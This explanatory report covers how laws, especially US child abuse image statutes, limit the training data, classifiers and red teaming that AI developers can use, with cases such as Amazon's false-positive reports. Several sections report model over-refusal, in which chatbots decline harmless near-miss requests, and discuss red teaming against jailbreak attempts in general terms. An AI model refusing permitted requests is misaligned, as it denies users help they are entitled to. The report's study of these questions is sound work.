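# How national content laws shape the safety training data that AI labs can collect

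## How safeguards are trained, and where the law intervenes

Safety training data are the examples of harmful or borderline requests, replies and images that AI developers use to train and test the safeguards on their models. To train a chatbot to refuse requests for phishing emails, for instance, a developer needs phishing emails, or at least requests for them. Collecting such examples is lawful for most kinds of harm but a crime for some. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means sexual images or videos of children, including generated ones in many legal systems. Possessing it is generally an offence, even for someone testing a safeguard. Other laws restrict personal data, banned propaganda and weapons secrets, and they vary from country to country. The quality of a safeguard therefore depends partly on what its developers could legally collect in the countries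 where they worked.

### Where the examples go in

A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers can filter out dangerous material before this stage begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms. A second program, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then check the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. Their strictest version skipped this check and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models did as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted up to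 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge. Although the method is meant to keep hazardous material out of a model, the researchers used a collection of that material to build the filter.

Refusal training comes later, when the developer trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both stages for one recent model. Its developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, then trained a separate "teacher" copy on safety data and merged its behaviour into the final model.

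Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that labels an input or output as allowed or harmful, so that the company can block it or send it for review. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting child abuse, gives the email spam filter as a familiar example in *Technical Innovation* (2025). In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed forbidden and permitted topics around chemical weapons and had a language model produce training examples for each. The classifiers raised the share of automated attempts to trick the model that were refused from 14% to over 95%.

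Before release, and again when the product changes, developers do red teaming, which means trying to make the model produce harmful output. Developers can then add successful attacks to the training data. Red teaming differs legally from the other uses because a successful test creates new harmful material. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, warns in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that this can happen even when testers are not seeking illegal content, and advises companies to set up reporting procedures in advance.

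### A fraud filter

As a harmless example, suppose a messaging company wants a classifier that stops fraud. Its staff gather positive examples, such as a text that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a security code. They also need negative examples, which should include near-misses as well as ordinary chat ("running late, start without me"). A near-miss might be a real bank's warning never to share a security code, or a customer asking whether a text she just received is genuine. Near-misses are more valuable than ordinary chat because they share most of their words with fraudulent texts but differ in purpose.

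The finished classifier makes a false positive if it blocks the worried customer and a false negative if it lets the fake bank through. In a chatbot, a false negative is a leak, and a false positive is an over-refusal, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Suppose the company tests three versions on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are frauds, 100 are near-misses and 800 are ordinary. Thirty of the frauds are investment scams. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

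| Training examples | Frauds stopped (of 100) | Frauds missed | Near-misses blocked (of 100) | Ordinary messages blocked (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 94 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| No near-misses | 95 | 5 | 70 | 4 |
| No investment scams | 72 | 28 | 5 | 4 |

The version without near-misses blocks 74 of 900 harmless messages, about 8%, and 70 of those 74 come from banks and their customers. The version without investment scams lets through 28 of the 100 frauds instead of 6. A company with no investment scams to train on probably has none to test on either, so its own test covers only the other 70 frauds and shows 4 misses, under 6%, while the true miss rate is 28%.

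Experiments on real models support the point about near-misses. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give another example of fraud, a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this request also teaches it to associate refusal with harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". To measure the effect, they removed the harmful content from their harmful training requests and gave what remained to a small open model. Before refusal training, the model refused under 4% of these harmless prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them.

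Adding harmless examples helps, but how much depends on which examples are used. When Xue and colleagues mixed in some 22,000 generic harmless examples, the model still refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. With just 248 harmless examples made from the harmful requests themselves, it refused 0.99%, but the share of harmful requests that got through on one test rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. These were small models whose earlier safety training had been removed, so the effects in a commercial chatbot would probably be in the same direction but differ in size.

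Classifier builders also train on near-misses, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the firm Astroware AI, describes a training set of 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are near-misses and 17% are ordinary harmless text. Across seven public tests, the smaller of its two classifiers wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

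Training on near-misses can also reduce leaks, which the fraud table does not show. When Sharma and colleagues added examples from their list of permitted topics to a general pool of harmless training text, the classifiers' robustness against attack improved by over 40%. The likely reason is that developers raise a classifier's sensitivity until it reaches a chosen limit on wrongful refusals. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry reaches that limit at a lower sensitivity, so it lets more attacks through.

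Over-refusal has become rare on average. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added refusals on 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 0.05% for a successor system. Results in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that models now answer nearly everything they should on the classic public tests of over-refusal. But these averages are a poor guide to refusal rates on questions close to a restricted subject. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26% of those in an expert one. Larger classifiers did better on both tests, which suggests that some of the errors came from limited ability rather than limited data.

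### The acts a law can restrain

Laws seldom mention training data as such. They restrain acts. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, sort the criminal law on sexual imagery by five of them: creating the content, possessing it, distributing it, making a tool that produces it, and making materials that teach others how. Seen from the desk of someone assembling safety training data, across all kinds of harm, the list looks a little different:

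- Scraping, which means gathering web pages by program. A crawler can pick up illegal files that nobody asked for.
- Possessing. Without a lawful copy there is nothing to train a classifier on and nothing to check it against.
- Generating. This covers the synthetic examples a developer makes on purpose and the outputs a red teamer provokes.
- Labelling. Somebody has to look at an example and decide whether it is harmful, and a law that bars access bars the looking.
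- Keeping. A developer who must delete examples after a set time cannot use them to retrain a classifier or to find out later why it failed.
- Sending data to a contractor or another country. Much of this work happens outside the company; Sharma and colleagues, for instance, got their pool of ordinary harmless text from outside contractors.

A law may close one of these and leave the others open, and may do so only for some people. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) maps this for CSAM, mostly from an American standpoint. Developers can obtain digital fingerprints of known images but, with narrow exceptions, not the images. The hotlines that receive reports of abuse are allowed to hold the images and train detection tools on them, but not to test whether a generative model can produce more. Police are allowed to do all of this but may lack the money or technical skill. So the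 organisations that have the models are mostly not the ones that have the legal power.

Malware is also dangerous, but developers who work with it are in a very different position. Kale and colleagues note that examples of malicious code are legal to write and to train on, and that leading labs build collections of them.

A rule can also deter work it does not forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described outside researchers who feared suspended accounts or lawsuits for breaking AI companies' terms of service. This fear gave them reason to choose less sensitive problems. Longpre and colleagues asked the companies for a safe harbor, a promise to protect good-faith testing. The term also refers to legal provisions that shield defined good-faith conduct from prosecution or liability.

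### Collection limits and output duties

All the restraints above are collection limits, which are legal rules on gathering, holding, making, labelling or transferring the data that goes into a safeguard. An output duty is a legal rule on what a deployed model must not generate or must refuse.

Users may be unable to tell from a chatbot's refusal whether a law caused it, or what kind of law. If a chatbot declines to explain how romance scams work, for example, a law may forbid services to describe methods of fraud. Or a privacy law may have stopped the developer from keeping messages between victims and fraudsters, so that the training set contained many scams but very few questions from worried relatives, and the model learned to refuse both. The company may also have decided to be careful, with no law involved.

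The effects of an output duty can be distinguished from those of a collection limit, though not conclusively, by whether they vary by country and which errors they cause. A company can usually restrict outputs in one country and lift the restriction in the next, whereas a collection limit applies where the developer did the work and affects the model wherever people use it. If a model refuses a request in one country but not in another, missing training data is therefore an unlikely cause. An output duty also normally leads to more refusals. A collection limit can cause over-refusal if the training data lacks harmless examples that resemble prohibited content, but it can also let prohibited content through if the data lacks examples of that content.

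A legal duty to control a model's outputs may even increase the amount of safety training data a developer has. China prescribes refusal tests, and a company that must pass one needs questions to prepare its model.

The evidence on rules about what a chatbot may say is much better than the evidence on limits to data collection. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it a few hundred questions and compare the answers with the rule. Measuring the effect of a collection limit would require a second model trained on the data that the law kept out, and the law usually forbids building one.

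### What developers use instead

The most common substitute for illegal images is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files, without anyone viewing the file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which also match images that look very similar. Perceptual matching copes with cropped or resized copies, but it compares the images and not the things they depict, so a new photograph of the same scene may well not match. Sexton (2026), technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, likewise describes it in *Separating fact from fiction* as a tool for material that child protection organisations or police already know. Thorn's list holds 76.6 million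 hashes, but it does not cover newly made images. Detecting those requires a classifier, which needs examples to train on.

Labs can use synthetic data, which is written by a model or by staff to stand in for real examples. This works well for fraud or chemistry, but it does not avoid the legal problem where generating the material is itself an offence.

Researchers also work with related lawful concepts. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used pictures of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for nudity. Such work addresses the worry that an image model can combine two things it has only seen separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on blond people and on people in glasses, with no overlap, and the models could then generate blond people in glasses. Ten AI companies, later eleven,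 had already agreed to address the risk of having children's images alongside adult sexual content in their training data, and to stress-test their models "within the bounds of law", in commitments that Thorn (2024) helped to broker. It is uncertain how far a result about glasses holds for abuse images, and Mai and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Lawful adult material has a known weakness as a stand-in, since filters for general adult content can miss signals specific to child abuse, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025).

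As a last resort, labs can work with a partner licensed to hold the illegal material itself. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) describes classifiers built on images that experts at NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency, had collected and labelled. The only images the paper could show were neutral images and adult pornography that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

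## United States law on child abuse images and the testing of models

Federal law in the United States allows almost nobody outside law enforcement to possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and it makes no exception for people who build safeguards. An American developer that wants to prevent its image generator from producing CSAM must therefore work without examples of it and test the generator without producing any.

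### The federal statutes

The main offences are in section 2252A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which still uses the older term "child pornography". The section makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute, transport, sell or possess such images, or to knowingly access one "with intent to view" it, so a person can break the law by opening a file that someone else stores. For a first offence, receiving or distributing carries five to 20 years in prison, while possession has no minimum sentence and a maximum of ten years, or 20 if an image shows a prepubescent child or one under 12. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties. A company that sends an image to a labelling contractor would probably be distributing it, which is a more serious offence than possessing it.

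Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, explains section 2256's definition of the material in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). The definition covers photographs of real children and computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor, but not drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. It also covers morphed images, in which someone has altered a picture of an identifiable child to make it sexual. Section 2252A makes it a separate offence to produce a morphed image with intent to distribute it, with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

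None of the defences is for research or testing. A person charged with possession has a defence if she had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. A tester might rely on this after one accidental image, but not if she had three or had shown the image to the colleague responsible for fixing the model. Another defence is that nobody used an actual minor to make the image, but it does not apply to morphed images, and the defendant must give notice of it at least 14 days before the trial.

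Drawings fall under section 1466A of the U.S. Code, titled *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It prohibits producing, distributing or receiving an obscene depiction "of any kind" of a minor, even if the minor does not exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a case about anime images, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected the defendant's argument that the minor must be real. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to review a conviction that they said rested on one hand-drawn cartoon.

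The legal test for obscenity has three parts. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This is harder to prove than possession of a photograph, which may be why prosecutors long neglected the section. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn counted 138 court decisions that cited it, against 7,475 that cited section 2252A. Generative AI has given prosecutors more use for the section. In 2026 a jury in Missouri convicted a man of using AI to produce obscene images (Justice Department, 2026).

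Another statute, section 2258A, requires online providers to report apparent CSAM but not to search for it. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of the material. Reports go to the CyberTipline, the American hotline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A provider with at least 100 million monthly users risks a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report, and up to $1 million after that, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 18, §2258A*.

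After reporting child abuse images, a provider must preserve the files for a year, so a large company may lawfully hold the images that a classifier would need. Section 2258B, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, protects companies from lawsuits and charges over these files. But it ties that protection to "reporting or preservation responsibilities", and training a classifier is hard to describe as either.

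### Images with no real child

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument that sexual images of children who do not exist, such as those a model can generate, have no victim and so are not a crime. Congress had extended the ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 1996 to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, and a trade association for the adult entertainment industry sued. Earlier rulings had allowed states to ban CSAM, obscene or not, because making it involves abusing a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. The justices reasoned that an image made without any child has no such connection to abuse.

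The government also defended the ban by arguing that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that the images might encourage abuse, that they might sustain the market for real material, and that they might make it harder to prove that a real photograph is real. The Court rejected all four arguments and struck down the extension.

Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and by adding section 1466A. Pfefferkorn doubts that the new phrase differs meaningfully from the old one, and no court had ruled on its constitutionality when she wrote in early 2024. Section 1466A is easier to defend constitutionally because it targets obscenity, and the First Amendment does not protect producing or distributing obscenity, whether or not the child is real.

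In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit applied these precedents to generative AI in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Judge Lee, 2026). Prosecutors in Wisconsin had charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. They had also charged him with sending such images to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal.

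The full opinion, reproduced by Law.co as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), depends on where Anderegg kept the images. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for merely possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession of CSAM even at home, in order to protect the children in the pictures. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, so *Osborne* did not directly apply. The government's reasons for treating them like images of actual children were the same ones the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002.

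Lee had misgivings about this result. He wrote a separate opinion, which one of the two other judges joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance because generated images are now nearly indistinguishable from photographs. The appeal did not cover the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images, which remain. The ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

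| Image | Main federal statute | Constitutional position |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or video of a real child | Section 2252A | No protection, even at home |
| Altered picture of an identifiable child | Section 2252A | Probably no protection; the Supreme Court left this open in 2002 |
| Realistic generated image of no real child, not obscene | Section 2252A, on its wording | Probably protected under the 2002 ruling |
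| Obscene image of no real child, generated or drawn | Section 1466A | Congress may ban production and distribution; the Seventh Circuit protects possession at home |

The last two rows offer a company little protection. The right in *Stanley* applies to a person at home, but developers run their tests in offices and data centres. The Seventh Circuit also ruled only on possession, whereas a successful test produces an image. Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, but any AI company would have one by the standard prosecutors planned to use in Anderegg's case. They planned to show that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet.

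A tester also cannot be sure which row applies to her. A jury decides whether an image is obscene. She might argue that an image made to repair a model has scientific value, but she would be making that argument as a defendant. An image may not count as involving "no real child" if the model that generated it was trained on photographs of abuse. Pfefferkorn argues that the First Amendment does not protect a generated image if the model's training data included such photographs. In his separate opinion, Lee raised the related possibility that demand for generated images could increase demand for real ones to train on. A tester who works with someone else's model may have no way to check what it was trained on.

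None of the defendants in these cases was testing a safeguard, and a prosecutor might well decline to charge a developer who was. But the developer would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion, and the Justice Department's public position leaves little room for distinctions. Its 2024 announcement of Anderegg's arrest quoted the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, as saying that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM".

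### Building a classifier without seeing the images

A company that wants a classifier to recognise sexual images of children, whether uploaded by users or generated by its own model, cannot start by collecting examples as it would for any other harm, because downloading one is the offence of receipt. If the company finds such images among its users' uploads, it must report and preserve them, but it has no clear right to train on them. It cannot ask staff to label them, because opening a file to view it is itself an offence. It also risks a charge of production if it generates substitutes, and a charge of distribution if it sends the files to a specialist firm.

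The company can still match hashes and train on lawful material such as adult pornography, with the weaknesses already described. To do more, it needs a partner. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that NCMEC is the only group the federal government authorises to handle CSAM. In such a partnership, the developer's engineers write and adjust the classifier, while people at an authorised organisation store and review the images and tell the engineers how the classifier performed.

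Engineers normally improve a model in short cycles of training it, looking at its mistakes and changing something. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of Thorn's models performs worse than expected, the team has to wait for its partners' feedback before it can go on. "It limits the velocity at which we can do some of this work," he said. The messaging company in the fraud example, by contrast, could read the 28 scams that its filter had missed, notice that most were about investments, and fix the gap that afternoon.

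The lost time Rust-Smith described doesn't necessarily make the final classifier worse, but it probably makes it lag behind, since offenders change their methods and each correction takes longer. The arrangement also favours organisations that already have partners. Thorn relies heavily on what Rust-Smith called "strong relationships" with its partners, which a new company doesn't have.

### Testing an image model

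Red teaming raises a harder problem, because a tester who gets a model to produce a child abuse image may commit an offence by doing so. The developer then possesses the image, and if it is a provider with a duty to report, it must report the image to NCMEC. It has no legal right to share the image within its team or train a safeguard on it. A security team that breaks into its own company's network doesn't face this problem, because the network is legal to possess.

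The federal statutes above concern visual depictions, so developers have more freedom to test what a chatbot will write. For images, they use lawful proxies. The Tech Coalition advises companies to have legal and child safety experts decide which risks they can test directly and which need an "adjacent" scenario. It says such tests still give meaningful insight into a system's weaknesses, though legal constraints limit what they can reveal.

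A proxy can show that a type of safeguard is unreliable. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from experiments like those described earlier, in which a child wearing glasses stands in for an illegal combination. Her team had automatically filtered about 94% of the images of children out of a model's training data, but the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. Developers who remove most pictures of children from a training set therefore cannot assume that the model is safe. But a company cannot learn from this result whether its own product, with its own filters, would produce an illegal image, because that would require someone to try to produce one with it.

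Some companies test up to the legal limit and prepare for the possibility that a test will accidentally produce illegal images. The Tech Coalition has written a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, and companies can also use it to report images produced in red teaming. The company uses the template to explain that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that investigators do not spend time looking for one. Using the template does not give the tester immunity.

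Outsiders know little about how far companies go in testing their models, even those that joined the commitments Thorn helped to broker, such as Meta, Microsoft and the image-sharing site Civitai. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but few companies discuss the subject, and Mithani suggests that they may fear the legal consequences. They may also fear bad publicity. The Tech Coalition warns that readers can take a large number of harmful outputs as a sign of a dangerous model when it reflects thorough testing, and notes that 500 such outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in 10 million.

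Rust-Smith said that Thorn's staff would do more red teaming and research on particular models if they could, but "there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. An ordinary software company is unlikely to take more legal risk than an organisation founded to fight child abuse.

### The case for a safe harbor

Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote a Stanford report on AI-generated CSAM in July 2025, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for this kind of testing. She argues that tens of millions of people use the big companies' models every day, so the public has an interest in making them as safe as possible. Offenders already probe the models undeterred by the law, while the people whose job is to find the same weaknesses before them work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Under current law, a company that tries to improve its model takes on a legal risk that a careless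 company avoids. A report commissioned by the Biden administration also noted the legal barriers and called for more research on red teaming.

Pfefferkorn sees weaker alternatives to a statute. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. It did something similar in 2022, when it adopted a policy of not charging "good-faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Security researchers had hesitated to report flaws because they risked charges under that law. A president could also issue an executive order. But a later administration can withdraw a comfort letter or an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could instead make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work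 on a large scale.

The 2022 policy is a useful but imperfect precedent. Unlike a flaw in a computer system, the output of a successful image test may itself be contraband, and the tester has to store it, report it and eventually destroy it. A safe harbor for CSAM testing would need rules for each of those steps. A promise not to prosecute would also leave companies open to civil suits, which a statute could bar. Section 2252A lets any "person aggrieved" by an offence sue for damages, and that could include the family of a real child whom a model's output resembled.

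Some states have already acted. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM, for example, has an exception for adversarial testing. The exception protects testers from prosecution under that law but not under federal law, which is stricter. It shows what one legislature considers reasonable, but a developer's lawyers could not safely approve a test based on it alone.

People who want to make abuse images could pose as safety testers to exploit a safe harbor. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting the immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would exclude an impostor acting alone, who could not produce an employment record. An employee with bad motives would still qualify, so companies would need to supervise the work closely and keep records of it.

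Under this limit, independent academics could test a model only if its developer agreed to hire them, so developers would choose their own examiners. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for these academics when they wrote about AI companies' terms of service. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post on one of Pfefferkorn's articles, criticizes the industry for often outsourcing red teaming to contractors in developing countries. An American statute could not protect these contractors from prosecution under their own countries' laws.

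Pfefferkorn has met another objection in Washington, that a safe harbor would help "Big Tech" when Congress ought to be punishing it. This is a weak argument about child safety. Companies would gain some legal certainty, but the immunity would cover work meant to protect children, and Congress could still punish companies whose products cause harm. Pixel Envy agrees that the law should change but raises a more serious doubt. It questions whether xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, much wants a safer model, except perhaps on CSAM itself. A safe harbor permits testing without requiring it, so it would most help companies that already want to test.

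A safe harbor for testing would also do little about many of the images now in circulation. Mithani notes that offenders make a lot of them with open-weight models whose training data included real abuse images, and better testing at a large company cannot change a model that people have already downloaded. A safe harbor may matter most for testing future open-weight models before release, since developers cannot recall them afterwards.

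### Bills in Congress

Congress has taken up several bills on AI and CSAM, but their sponsors' stated aims do not include protecting people who test models. The PROACTIV AI Data Act comes closest. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced it in July 2025, after Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 entries of likely CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many leading image generators. According to Cornyn's announcement, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidance on screening training data for known CSAM. Companies that followed the guidance would get limited liability protection if their web crawlers accidentally picked up illegal files.

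The bill would help with scraping, the first of the acts that a developer performs. At present, a company that looks for CSAM in its own data may learn something that increases its legal risk, which gives it a reason not to look. The bill would weaken that reason. But it covers files that a company finds by accident, whereas a red team deliberately tests whether a model can generate an illegal image.

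The ENFORCE Act, which passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025, would increase the penalties. According to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025), the act would update the definition of "modified" CSAM and give convictions under section 1466A the same collateral consequences as convictions for other CSAM offences. Cornyn's summary includes no exception for testing. Without one, the act would increase the consequences of a conviction under section 1466A, the statute most likely to apply to a red team's output.

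Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin drafted the U.S. Senate's *STOP CSAM Act of 2026* (2026) as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its stated purposes are to support victims, make the technology industry more accountable and transparent, and improve the rights of people depicted in intimate forgeries. They do not include protecting people who test AI models. Among other things, the Act would protect the personal information of child witnesses and extend restitution (money a convicted person must pay to victims) to section 1466A offences involving an identifiable child.

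A safe harbor for testing could be a small, bipartisan bill. Pfefferkorn's model is the REPORT Act of 2024, which extended the time that companies must preserve reported material to one year. She and her colleagues had found that the earlier, shorter period made it hard for police to follow up reports. The Senate passed the Act by unanimous consent and the House by a voice vote. It would be harder to win support for a bill to protect testing, because its supporters would have to explain in public why some people should be allowed to risk producing child abuse images.

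### OpenAI's request

In April 2026 OpenAI itself asked for such protection. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) mostly recommends company practices for reporting abuse and building safeguards, but it also asks states to create a legal safe harbor for good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence, develop protective technology, and "conduct safety research and red-teaming". The safe harbor would not cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. Such state laws, like Arkansas's exception, could not stop a federal prosecution, so OpenAI also asks federal policymakers for clear protections for "good-faith image-based red teaming", in cooperation with the Justice Department.

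OpenAI has an interest in a law that would reduce its legal risk, but its proposal is still useful evidence about the existing rules. A leading developer would have little reason to ask publicly for permission to test with images if its lawyers believed it already had that permission. The document opens with praise from NCMEC's president and from the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, who lead an AI task force that OpenAI co-chairs for the industry. Their statements welcome the plan as a whole but do not mention the safe harbor.

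Other proposals for state law would increase the need for the safe harbor. OpenAI wants every state to ban AI-generated CSAM explicitly, as 45 had done by August 2025. It also wants states to punish attempts to produce it, even when a model's safeguards block the request, and says this would allow action when "offenders repeatedly test safeguards". Red teams also test safeguards repeatedly. Their members could argue that they expected no illegal output to result because they hoped the model would refuse, and so lacked intent, but the record of their requests might look much like an offender's. A state that adopted the rule on attempts without the safe harbor would put testers at greater legal risk than before.

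## Amazon's search of its training data for child abuse images

A developer that is not allowed to test whether its image model can generate CSAM can still try to keep it out of the model's training data. In 2025 Amazon searched data it had gathered for its AI models and sent about 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images and videos to NCMEC, which runs the American hotline. Nearly all of the reports were mistakes. For months, journalists and politicians took the first few hundred thousand reports as evidence of huge numbers of AI-generated abuse images.

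### What Amazon scanned and reported

Amazon used hash matching to check billions of files against a list of known abuse images, and removed every match before training. Bloomberg investigated the resulting reports in January 2026. In its article, which The Star ran in full as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, an Amazon spokesperson said that about 99.97% of the reports came from "non-proprietary training data", which the company had obtained from outside sources.

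Perceptual hashing, which also catches altered copies, requires a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more copies that someone has cropped or recoloured, but it also flags more unrelated pictures. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon had deliberately set an "over-inclusive" threshold, which produced many false positives. According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, a later human review of the 1,098,047 reports confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives.

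A fairly accurate scan can produce such a result because abuse images are a tiny share of the web. Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items. If the number was three billion, the scan wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 2,700 (under 0.04%). But only about three files in two million were confirmed CSAM, so the scan raised about 250 false alarms for each confirmed file.

Amazon used the same loose threshold for cleaning its training set and for reporting files to NCMEC. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning, because losing a million harmless files out of billions barely affects a model, while missing an abuse image may do real damage. Reporting is different, because every report makes work for NCMEC and perhaps for the police.

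### Reports that nobody could use

Fallon McNulty, who directs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable". They gave almost no information about where a file came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) adds NCMEC's complaint that the reports included neither the suspected file nor its hash. NCMEC therefore could not check a match, ask a website to remove the image or tell the police where to look. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

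Amazon's reports lacked actionable detail partly because of the kind of data involved. When a photo storage service finds an abuse image, it can usually identify the account that uploaded it. A file gathered by a web crawler has no account attached, and the best lead is often the address of the page. In a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*), Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack actionable detail, and had set up a separate channel so that they would not dilute its other reports. Federal law required Amazon to report apparent CSAM but not to supply the details that NCMEC wanted.

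But Amazon could have provided more than it did. After Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry in April 2026, Amazon (2026) replied that it had identified web addresses for the confirmed files, where available, and given them to NCMEC. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* quotes NCMEC's account that an Amazon representative had earlier said the company intentionally designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the user.

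By August 2026, Amazon had started having people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Its reports now include source addresses, file names and the files themselves.

### How the reports became "AI-generated images"

NCMEC's reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, ticking it means the file is believed to be AI-generated, but Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had learned from interviews that companies ticked it for several other reasons. A company might tick it because a user had typed a request for abuse images to a chatbot, or had uploaded a known abuse image as part of a prompt. Amazon ticked it for files found in training data.

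In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline described AI-generated abuse images as "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports, and OpenAI, the next largest source, had sent 75,000. The next day the newspaper added, in a correction quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, that the total also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong about Amazon's reports. Six months later Amazon told Bloomberg that none of them concerned AI-generated material.

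Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year involved no AI-generated CSAM. Her letter at first described all 380,000 of Amazon's reports as known abuse images. She added a correction about false positives the next day. Amazon's later review showed that very few of its reports for the year involved abuse images.

The mistake had spread by then. Pfefferkorn notes that the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models cited the *Times* article as evidence of an alarming rise in AI-generated material. In a July 2026 paper, even Kale and colleagues, who are child safety specialists, count more than 440,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as reports of AI-generated material.

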